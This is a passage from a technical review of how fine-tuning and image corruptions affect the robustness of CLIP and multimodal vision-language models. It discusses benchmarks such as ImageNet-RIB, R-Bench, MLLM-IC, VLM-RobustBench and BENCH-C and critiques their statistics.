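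Fine-tuning CLIP models on the whole of ImageNet seems to help them on corrupted images. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested downloaded CLIP models both zero-shot and after ImageNet training. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the two billion images of LAION-2B, the zero-shot version scored 70.2% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-C, a drop of 27.2 points. The ImageNet-trained version scored 85.5% and 63.0%, a smaller drop of 22.5 points. But it did worse on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, scoring 68.8% against the zero-shot version's 80.6%. The ImageNet training may have included image augmentation that resembles some corruptions, so fine-tuning itself may not explain all of the gain on ImageNet-C.

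### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Hwang and colleagues' own benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), uses much smaller fine-tuning sets. It consists of eight datasets related to ImageNet, each of which serves in turn as the training set while the other seven serve as tests:

- **ImageNet-V2:** newly collected photographs that imitate the original test set.
- **ImageNet-A:** photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 finds them difficult.
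- **ImageNet-R** and **ImageNet-Sketch:** artistic renditions and black-and-white sketches.
- **ObjectNet:** objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds.
- **ImageNet-Cartoon** and **ImageNet-Drawing:** ImageNet validation photographs that software has redrawn.
- **ImageNet-C:** the corrupted validation photographs.

The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on dataset i is

RI_i = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ( A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j) )

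where n is the number of datasets, A_pre^(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and A_i^(j) is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on i. This is Taori and colleagues' relative robustness averaged over the seven test sets. The mean of RI over all eight choices of i gives one summary figure, the mRI.

The main experiments took models already trained on ImageNet's labels and fine-tuned each for 10 epochs, using the optimiser stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.001. In the table, "AugReg" is a recipe for image augmentation and regularisation, and ImageNet-21K is a larger labelled collection of 14 million images. The accuracies are averages over the eight sets for ViT-B/16, and the last column is the accuracy before fine-tuning plus the mRI.

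| Pretraining | Before (%) | mRI (points) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet + AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-21K + AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

The two CLIP models started highest and ended lowest. Their high starting point explains little of the loss, since the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg began only 3 to 4 points lower and lost far less. The result was not due to chance either, because the standard error of LAION-2B's mRI over three random seeds was below 0.1.

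A randomly initialized head cannot be the cause, because these models started with heads already trained on ImageNet. This may be why LP-FT barely helped. The LAION-2B model's mRI was −37.1 with LP-FT.

To find the cause of the collapse, Hwang and colleagues also compared the network's features before and after fine-tuning. They found an especially large change in one layer of the sixth transformer block, but freezing that layer during fine-tuning worsened the mRI to −50.1, so the change does not seem to cause the collapse.

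### Results on ImageNet-C alone

The mRI combines corruptions with natural shifts and redrawn photographs, and the models rank differently on corruptions alone. Before fine-tuning, the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg led on ImageNet-C with 66.5%, ahead of LAION-2B (63.0%) and OpenAI's CLIP (62.6%). Hwang and colleagues attribute this lead to AugReg, whose augmentations include brightness and contrast changes like those in the test.

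They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet's validation photographs, with these results on ImageNet-C.

| Pretraining | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet + AugReg | 56.0 | 59.5 | +3.5 |
| ImageNet-21K | 58.3 | 59.8 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-21K + AugReg | 66.5 | 69.7 | +3.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 62.6 | 45.7 | −16.9 |
| LAION-2B | 63.0 | 41.8 | −21.2 |

The models had trained on the clean version of every ImageNet-C test image, so the supervised models' small gains may come partly from memorization. The CLIP models lost 17 and 21 points even though they had trained on the same clean images.

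Fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which do not share photographs with ImageNet-C in this way, did more damage. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 63.0% to 24.5% after training on ImageNet-V2, and to 8.5% after training on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet model with AugReg started at 56.0% and scored 57.4% after ImageNet-V2 and 53.5% after ImageNet-A.

A model can have a positive mRI and still lose accuracy on corrupted images. The ImageNet model with AugReg had an mRI of +1.3, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 56.0% to 53.8% when averaged over the seven other fine-tuning sets. Much of the overall gain came from sets that resemble each other. For example, training on ImageNet-R raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 28.0% to 46.7%, partly because the two sets share images, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to 52.0%. Another supervised ViT-B/16, trained with a different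 optimisation method, had an mRI of +2.5 but lost 0.8 points on ImageNet-C.

### Zero-shot CLIP as the starting point

To check whether the earlier ImageNet training had caused the collapse, Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models directly, with a classifier built from the text encoder. Average accuracy over the eight sets still fell, from 53.5% to 16.1% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, from 50.2% to 19.0% for one pretrained on LAION-400M, and from 48.8% to 16.3% for OpenAI's.

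The clearest evidence on the amount of pretraining data comes from ViT-B/32 models. The mRI was −7.3 for a model pretrained on 100 million LAION images, −23.8 for 400 million and −33.0 for two billion. The model pretrained on 100 million images had the lowest score before fine-tuning, at 38.6%, and the highest afterward, at about 31%. But its weights came from a separate project on how CLIP learns to spot written text from captions, so it may differ from the other models in more than the number of images.

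The ResNet-50 results are weaker evidence. Models pretrained on 12 million and 15 million images lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's model lost 24.1, but the first two had started at just 21.4% and 15.3%. All three ended between 12% and 15%. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional ConvNeXt pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, while the ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

Another test used ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on the 196 classes of Stanford Cars. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 41.6% to 2.9% for the LAION-2B model, from 35.9% to 2.6% for OpenAI's model, and from 27.3% to 20.8% for the 100-million-image model. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell by almost the same proportion, from 66.6% to 6.8%. This is general forgetting of ImageNet's classes, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a model especially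 sensitive to noise or blur.

### Methods that limit forgetting

Several methods try to keep what the pretrained model knew. **WiSE-FT** fine-tunes as usual and then averages the old and new weights:

W = α · W_pre + (1 − α) · W_FT

Setting α = 1 gives the pretrained model, and α = 0 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either of them. A **model soup** averages more than two sets of weights. Hwang and colleagues made one from equal shares of the pretrained model, the ordinary fine-tuned one, and models trained with two regularisation methods, EWC and LwF.

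**EWC** (elastic weight consolidation) adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_pre,i)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight i, so that important weights move less. **LwF** (learning without forgetting) instead penalises differences between the new and old models' predictions on the new images.

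**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and, for some of them, learns a small correction that is the product of two thin matrices. **FLYP** ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images with text, using captions made from the class names.

The next table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-C for two of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 models, averaged over the seven other fine-tuning sets.

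| Method | ImageNet-21K + AugReg (%) | LAION-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| LoRA | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| EWC | 65.3 | 49.0 |
| Model soup | 67.5 | 43.3 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 67.1 | 40.0 |
| LwF | 65.4 | 24.3 |
| LP-FT | 62.8 | 20.1 |

With weight averaging, the ImageNet-21K model no longer loses accuracy on corrupted images and gains up to one percentage point. No method in the table prevents a loss for the LAION-2B model, and the best one limits the loss by learning little. After LoRA training on ImageNet-V2, the LAION-2B model classified 78.1% of those training images correctly, up from 75.6%. With linear probing, it kept 60.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C and reached 82.8% on the training images. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% on the training images, but accuracy on training images may just reflect memorisation, so these figures don't show which method would best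 classify new images from the task.

Averaging weights works badly when the two models are too different. With equal shares of old and new weights, WiSE-FT on ImageNet-A raised the LAION-2B model's accuracy on the training images by only 5 points, to 46.5%, while its ImageNet-C accuracy fell to 26.7%. A larger share of old weights is much safer. At α = 0.9, mRI improved from −21.6 to −2.4 for the LAION-2B model and from −18.1 to −1.6 for OpenAI's. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this α by its results on the test sets, so these results show what WiSE-FT could achieve with ideal tuning.

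FLYP hardly helped the large CLIP models. Starting from zero-shot LAION-2B, the ViT-B/16 had an mRI, which pools ImageNet-C with the other sets, of −36.6 with FLYP and −37.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA did worse from the same starting point, with an mRI of −52.5 and an average accuracy of about 1%. Accuracy that low suggests unsuitable training settings more than a weakness of LoRA itself, but the result still shows that training few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

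### Adapters, LoRA and prompts in question answering

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 ways of adapting models that generate answers and captions. The models pass image features from a CLIP ResNet-101 to a small language model, BART or T5. The methods mainly adapt the language model, so the results provide little evidence about forgetting in the image encoder. The comparison also has no unadapted baseline, so it can only rank the methods against one another.

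Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, the paper tested adapters, which are small trainable layers inside a frozen network, and soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed before the input. One variant, the Hyperformer, uses a shared network to generate the adapters' weights for each task. The image tests used 19 corruptions at five severities plus a blank image, for 96 conditions in all. The text tests used 87 conditions, from typing errors to rewritten sentences. The main results give retention, which the paper calls relative robustness, at severity 5.

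Chen and colleagues conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning at similar clean accuracy. For corrupted images, that conclusion depends on measuring robustness by retention, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps when images are corrupted. Multiplying retention by clean accuracy gives the accuracy on corrupted images, shown here for the BART model on two question-answering sets.

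| Method | VQAv2 retention (%) | VQAv2 corrupted accuracy (%) | GQA retention (%) | GQA corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 84.9 | 56.6 | 89.2 | 49.1 |
| Single adapter | 85.8 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 44.7 |
| Hyperformer | 85.4 | 55.8 | 90.1 | 47.3 |
| Single LoRA | 84.8 | 55.4 | 82.6 | 43.9 |

Full fine-tuning gave the most correct answers on corrupted images in both VQAv2 and GQA. The single adapter retained slightly more accuracy on VQAv2, but the two methods differed by less than a point on either measure. The "single" methods share one set of trainable parts across all tasks, which seems to hurt them on GQA. Using a separate LoRA module for each task raised retention on GQA to 91.2%. Soft prompts did poorly even on clean images, scoring 44% to 47% on VQAv2, compared with 66.8% for full fine-tuning.

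The adapter's advantage is more convincing for corrupted questions. On VQAv2, the adapter retained 77.6% of its accuracy and full fine-tuning retained 73.7%, which is about 50.7% correct against 49.2%. Changes to single characters did the most harm, and zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption.

Retention on these tasks also overstates how well the models process images. With a blank image, the methods kept more than half of their accuracy on the three tasks that include text. In captioning, where the image is the only source of information, average retention under corruption was only 68% to 70%.

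Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of adaptation data from 20% to 100% of the training set. More data raised clean performance but lowered retention. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that too little data destroys robustness. The two results are compatible because retention can fall while accuracy on corrupted images rises, and because even Chen and colleagues' smallest subsets held at least tens of thousands of examples.

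### Small datasets and the choice of optimiser

Much of the collapse in ImageNet-RIB comes from fine-tuning on small datasets such as ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 images. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a zero-shot LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet's training images, accuracy fell sharply on both the shifted sets and ordinary ImageNet images, then recovered as they added images. A supervised ImageNet-21K model also lost accuracy with fewer than 10 images per class, but the loss was much smaller.

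The training recipe matters even more. Lower learning rates with SGD only delayed the forgetting. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, raised LAION-2B's mRI from −38.1 to −4.8 at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the model still learned 99.7% of its training images. Papers on fine-tuning CLIP commonly use settings like these. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 gave an mRI of −56.1.

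Hwang and colleagues stress that the CLIP models still lost the most under the gentler recipe, but their final accuracy was no longer the lowest. The LAION-2B model started at an average of 61.5% and lost 4.8 points, ending at about 57%, well above the ImageNet model with AugReg at about 44%. The finding that models with more pretraining data end up less robust therefore holds for the SGD recipe but not for fine-tuning in general.

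The zero-shot models, which had no earlier ImageNet training, did better still when fine-tuned with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their mRI was −2.6 for LAION-2B, −2.2 for LAION-400M and −0.9 for OpenAI's model. These scores pool all eight datasets. A pooled score hid losses on ImageNet-C in the supervised models, so the effect of this gentler fine-tuning on robustness to corruptions alone is uncertain.

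## Question-answering benchmarks with corrupted images

Question-answering benchmarks test whether a complete multimodal model still answers correctly when the picture is bad, which tests of the encoder alone can't show. Researchers take an existing set of questions about pictures, damage the pictures, and leave the questions, answer options and answer key unchanged. Since the text stays the same, a change in accuracy comes either from the image or from chance. The method needs little new material, because one question set and a script can produce as many test conditions as a laboratory can run. It also keeps every flaw of the original set, including questions that a model can answer without the picture.

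### How the benchmarks developed

An early example is *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022), which corrupted images and text in separate tests. Across five tasks, zoom blur did the most harm, while glass blur and brightness changes did the least. Zoom blur also badly harmed most of the ordinary image classifiers in the study, and brightness changes harmed them least, which suggests that these effects arise in the vision component. In the text tests, changing single characters did more harm than changing words or whole sentences.

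The 2024 benchmark MMCBench tests image captioning. According to Li and colleagues, it uses 29 corruptions and measures how similar a model's caption for a corrupted image is to its caption for the clean one, so people don't have to write correct captions. They object that a model gets a perfect score if it gives the same wrong caption both times.

R-Bench compares models' answers with human-written ones. Its 33 corruptions cover seven steps between the scene and the model: interference in the scene, interference at the camera, conversion to digital form, compression, transmission, decoding and later processing. For the scene and camera steps, a camera on a small wheeled robot took a good photograph and then a second one of the same view under worse conditions, for example with part of the lens covered. Software produced the damage for the other five steps. The 1,485 questions are divided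 equally among multiple choice, short open answers and captions.

In a 2024 test of 20 models, GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.635 out of 1 on damaged images. Five volunteers answered the same questions. In that comparison, the volunteers scored 0.909 on multiple choice and GPT-4o scored 0.735, but their caption scores were almost equal (0.425 for the volunteers and 0.414 for GPT-4o).

Every model had its lowest average score on captions, and Li and colleagues conclude that corruption does more harm when a task requires a more complex answer. But even people scored only 0.425 on captions, so the low scores must partly reflect strict scoring. Between the mildest and strongest corruptions, GPT-4o's caption score fell by 6% in relative terms, from 0.424 to 0.400, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10%, from 81.8% to 73.9%. In Chen and colleagues' tests of smaller models, corruption reduced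 captioning performance more than question answering, so the effect may depend on the model or the scoring.

Comparisons between corruption strengths in R-Bench are also imprecise. Each task's 495 questions are split evenly among three strengths, so each strength has only about 165 questions, and the questions differ between strengths. This may be why ShareGPT4V, an open model, scored higher on open questions at high strength (0.647) than at medium strength (0.615).

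Most models did worst on damage from the scene and the camera. Li and colleagues suspect that training data contain plenty of compressed images but few photographs with this kind of damage. People found these images hard too. GPT-4o scored 0.572 on camera damage and people scored 0.602, a smaller gap than for decoding errors (0.620 and 0.708). GPT-4o fell furthest behind people on the group of photographs damaged by glare, darkness, obstructions and camera shake (0.533 and 0.629).

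Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, divided the questions more finely. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, tests 34 capabilities under 40 types of corruption. The capabilities are grouped under broader headings such as recognising objects, judging spatial relations and reasoning from outside knowledge. They also ran 11 models on a small version of the benchmark with 50 questions per capability. Four of the models scored as follows.

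| Model | Clean (%) | All corruptions (%) | Blur (%) | Geometric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 58.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 78.7 |

GPT-4o scored 4 points higher than the much older LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but 4.5 points lower under blur. On R-Bench it easily beat the same LLaVA model at every corruption strength, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. GPT-4o's weakness seems to be in recognising objects and their parts, where it scored 57.8% on corrupted images against LLaVA's 67.6%. At reasoning from knowledge, it scored 65.9% against 48.7%. Without clean-image scores for each capability, it is unclear how much of the recognition gap came from the corruption.

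Developers can use the full grid to check the corruptions and tasks relevant to their application. For DeepSeek-VL, an open model from 2024, raising blur from severity 1 to severity 5 cut accuracy by about 25% on recognising objects and parts and by about 17% on spatial questions. Blur is therefore a greater concern for a developer who wants to identify players in sports photographs than for one who only needs to know where the players are.

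### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues tested 49 kinds of image change. They applied 42 at three strengths and the other seven, such as flips and greyscale, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. The first version of the benchmark covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings. The detailed results below are for nine models from the first version that answered directly with a letter.

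Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam questions with ten options each. They report both the drop in accuracy and the relative corruption error, which is that drop divided by the visual gain (accuracy with the clean image minus accuracy without the image).

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. A loss of 100% would mean that the model did no better than with no image.

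| Questions | Model | Clean (%) | No image (%) | Visual gain (points) | Worst drop (points) | Worst relative error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 55 |
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 30.2 | 63 |
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 29.4 | 62 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 104 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 23.8 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 79 |
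| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 23.7 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 85 |

On MMMU-Pro, the worst corruption removed a larger share of what the image contributed, even though accuracy dropped less. Saxena and colleagues call corruptions with a relative error above 100% truly adversarial, since the model would do better without the picture. But relative error becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points is one or two questions out of 532.

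Reasoning before answering can make a model more dependent on the image. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Its worst corruption lowered that score by 23.1 points to 26.9%, almost the same as the direct version's 26.2% on corrupted images.

### Glass blur and upsampling

Mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening, which leaves only a tenth of the original brightness, lowered them by 1.6. (One breakdown in the first version of the paper gives a 4.0-point loss from darkening for the Qwen models, which must be an error because only 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong.) Strong upsampling, which enlarges the image, caused the largest losses, of up to 34 points. The strongest elastic stretching caused losses of 23 to 29 points. Saxena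 and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that these changes disturb the encoder's patches, while darkening and compression leave the arrangement of edges intact.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the software created the glass blur. Programs usually swap pixels with near neighbours and then smooth the result. The appendix lists only the smoothing width for each of the three strengths (0.5, 0.9 and 1.3). In all four model families, the loss shrank as the width increased. For the InternVL3.5 models, it fell from 9.8 points to 8.3 and then 7.1. The amount of swapping may have stayed the same, so that the "high" setting smoothed away more of the jagged edges. The strengths would then be in the wrong order, with the "mild" setting the harshest. The loss of 8 points would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence that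 models fail on images that people find only slightly damaged. Differences in how the blur was made might also explain why the 2022 benchmark found glass blur among the least harmful corruptions.

The appendix describes upsampling only as "interpolation" with enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Interpolation makes an enlarged picture look soft but removes none of its content, so a loss of around 30 points is surprising. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its width and height, which discards about 98% of its pixels, lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points and the InternVL3.5 models' scores by 9.7. The upsampling loss would make more sense if the software cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, because a factor of 6 would then leave only 1/36 of the scene. The published settings do not show whether it did. If so, most of the 34-point loss would reflect missing content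 rather than sensitivity to resampling. A model's own resizing can also weaken or strengthen any corruption before the image reaches the encoder.

Calling models "spatially fragile" generalizes from a few bad cases. Rotation and shear were not among the worst corruptions on MMBench. In MLLM-IC, geometric changes applied uniformly to the whole image were the least harmful family, with an average accuracy of 63.9% against 65.0% on clean images, while distortions that reshape separate regions lowered it to 59.3%. Models seem to do badly when a corruption scrambles or bends edges locally, and well under JPEG compression, which at its strongest setting lowered the Qwen and InternVL3.5 models' scores by less than one point.

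Turning the images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, more than most of the corruptions did at their highest strength. Mirroring the images lowered scores by 6.9 points, though some answers marked wrong may correctly describe the mirrored image.

### How large a difference has to be

Most of the 133 settings changed accuracy by only a few points, and some of these changes are within sampling error. Let h be the share of questions on which a model's answer goes from right to wrong under a corruption, and g the share on which it goes from wrong to right. The drop is h − g, and with n questions its standard error is

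SE = √( (h + g − (h − g)²) / n )

Mild glass blur changed 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench from right to wrong and lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, so it must have changed 2.3% from wrong to right. With 869 questions, the standard error of the drop is 1.2 points and the 95% interval is about 6 to 11 points, so the loss is clearly not due to chance.

Averaged over the nine models and all corruptions at low strength, h and g were 1.8% and 1.1% on MMBench and 2.2% and 1.7% on MMMU-Pro, which gives 95% margins of about ±1.1 and ±1.7 points. Saxena and colleagues call a drop of up to one point benign and one of one to three points mild, so when effects are this small, a single model can easily fall into the wrong class by chance.

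The same problem affects their finding that severity predicts harm poorly. They counted how often a corruption did more harm at one strength than at the next one up, which happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect real behaviour because they fixed all the random seeds. With fixed seeds, a second run on the same questions will give the same result, but another 532 questions could give a different one. If a corruption has no effect, chance decides the order of its scores at the three strengths, and only one of the six possible orders runs steadily from least to most harm. A benchmark with many harmless corruptions will therefore show many reversals. The reversal for glass blur is more credible because it appeared in every model family.

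All 133 comparisons also use the same clean score. If a model scored low on the clean images by chance, most corruptions will seem to help it. This may have happened to Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, where 74% of the corruption settings raised its accuracy.

### BENCH-C and the most unstable questions

Many questions tell little about robustness because a model gives the same answer to them whatever happens to the picture. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built BENCH-C from questions on which answers change. They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing sets, applied 19 corruptions at five severities, and collected answers from three small models. For one model, one question and one corruption, let p_k be the share of the five severities at which the model picks option k. With K options,

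inconsistency = (1 − Σ_k p_k²) / (1 − 1/K)

The result is 0 if the model picks the same option every time, even a wrong one. If it picks A at three severities and B at two on a four-option question, the result is (1 − 0.52) / 0.75 = 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged this result over corruptions and models, added a term that favours varied pictures and questions, and kept the 849 questions with above-average scores. Many of these questions are about web pages, maps or charts.

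This selection makes differences between models easier to detect with few questions. It also makes BENCH-C overstate the effect of corruption on the full pool, and its averages add to this by giving extra weight to the most unstable questions. Five of the 13 models tested show the range of results.

| Model | Clean (%) | Drop (points) | Corrupted (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 | 11.5 | 55.2 | 82.8 |
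| Kimi-VL-A3B | 63.0 | 9.6 | 53.4 | 84.8 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 6.3 | 51.7 | 89.1 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 4.0 | 40.1 | 90.9 |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 4.1 | 31.1 | 88.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption also reduced its accuracy the most. Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models use fine details, which blur destroys, while weaker ones rely on coarse features that survive. The results for the reasoning model tested in VLM-RobustBench fit this idea.

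Part of the pattern also arises because a model can only lose answers that it had right. Suppose corruption replaces a share r of a model's answers with random picks among four options. Its accuracy a then changes by r × (0.25 − a). If r is 10% for both models, Qwen2.5-VL loses 4.2 points and Emu3 loses 1.0. To produce the actual drops, r would have to be about 28% for Qwen2.5-VL and 40% for Emu3, which would make Emu3 less stable. These figures are rough because the number of options varies between questions, but they show that a larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model is more fragile.

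Comparing models with similar clean accuracy avoids this difficulty. SAIL-VL-1.6 lost 6.3 points from a clean accuracy of 58.0%, while Idefics3 lost 9.4 points from 56.1%. Idefics3 lost more despite starting lower, so neither a higher starting point nor the random-guess argument can explain the gap.

BENCH-C also has a score for how corruption affects a model's confidence. It uses two quantities, computed from the probability p_k that the model gives to each option:

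S = −Σ_k p_k log p_k / log K

C = | correct − max p_k |

S is uncertainty, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. C is the calibration error, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Writing ΔS and ΔC for the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score is

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ [−ΔC]₊

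Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly with 90% confidence, then gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence when the image is blurred. Its calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.95. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options, its uncertainty falls by 0.13, and the RAS is −0.85 − 0.85 × 0.13 = −0.96. The second term adds a penalty for becoming more confident while becoming less reliable.

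The third term penalises "hesitation", meaning that a model becomes less certain while its calibration improves. This can penalise sensible behaviour. For example, a model that is wrong on both images loses part of its reward for dropping from 90% to 50% confidence. The penalties can also never raise the score, so a model whose confidence fluctuates with no change on average gets a negative score.

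RAS and the drop in accuracy rank the 13 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and no model moving by more than two places, although Sui and colleagues say the two measures are not highly consistent. RAS is more useful for inspecting single corruptions, where it can reveal a confident error that does not show up in average accuracy.

### Can a worse picture improve the answer?

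Several of these studies found that accuracy sometimes rose under corruption. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* treats this as a real effect and calls it the visual quality paradox. Its experiments include the mathematics benchmark MathVista and the text-reading benchmark TextVQA.

| Questions | Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
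|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| MathVista | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| MathVista | Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| TextVQA | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 63.8 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| TextVQA | Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

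Corrupting the images raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MathVista by about one point on average. Qwen-2.5-VL, which is far better at MathVista, did not improve under any of the five corruptions. On TextVQA, every model lost accuracy under every corruption, and Qwen-2.5-VL lost almost 24 points under defocus blur.

The proposed explanation is that corruption sharpens attention. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers measured how strongly the answer draws on each part of the picture and divided this by the same measurement for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." The result, called relative attention, highlights the parts that matter for the question. They then computed its entropy, which is low when attention concentrates on a few places. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the entropy generally fell as corruption became stronger. In one example, an image token from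 a noisy picture of a germinating plant also decoded to the word "plants" in the last layer, while the clean picture gave irrelevant words.

However, a model that concentrates its attention may be attending to the wrong places. It may attend to fewer places because the rest of the picture no longer contains anything distinct. The entropy figures are averages over a whole question set, so they don't show whether sharper attention goes with better answers. A more convincing test would compare questions whose answers went from wrong to right with those whose answers went from right to wrong. If sharper attention helps, entropy should fall more in the first group, and attention should move towards the part of the picture that holds the answer.

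Chance is a simpler explanation for most of the gains. The five small rises for LLaVA-1.5 are all measured against the same clean score of 23.3, so one unlucky clean run would produce all of them. BENCH-C allows a better check because it reports changes in both directions. At the lowest severity, accuracy rose in only 28 of the 247 combinations of 13 models and 19 corruptions. The largest rise was 1.3 points, for Falcon2 with changed brightness, where 40 answers went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Saxena and colleagues found only a few gains on average across models, all below half a point, and draw no strong conclusion from them.

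Weak dependence on the image would explain why the gains tend to appear on certain tasks. If a model can answer mostly without the image, corruption does little harm, and random changes in its answers can raise or lower accuracy. For example, on MathVista, motion blur lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, from 57.6% to 27.9% on questions about figures but raised it from 41.8% to 43.8% on geometry problems. Geometry problems often give the lengths and angles in the text, whereas the value of a bar in a chart appears only in the image.

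In the strongest remaining case, LLaVA-1.6 gained 4.2 points on MathVista with fog and 3.3 with noise. These gains are harder to dismiss as chance, although they are the largest of many comparisons. The fog results also need some caution because every fog score for Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision in the detailed tables is identical to the clean score. This suggests that the researchers copied the rows by mistake or that the models never received the fogged images. Partly because ordinary restoration often failed to help, the researchers proposed VQ-TTT, which adjusts the image and the encoder at test time.

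Mild corruption may help some models, perhaps because a little blur removes distracting texture, but the evidence so far is mostly score changes of a few points in weak models. The losses on text are several times larger and appear in every model tested, which is why *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) devotes a benchmark to reasoning about text in damaged images.

### From benchmark scores to real photographs

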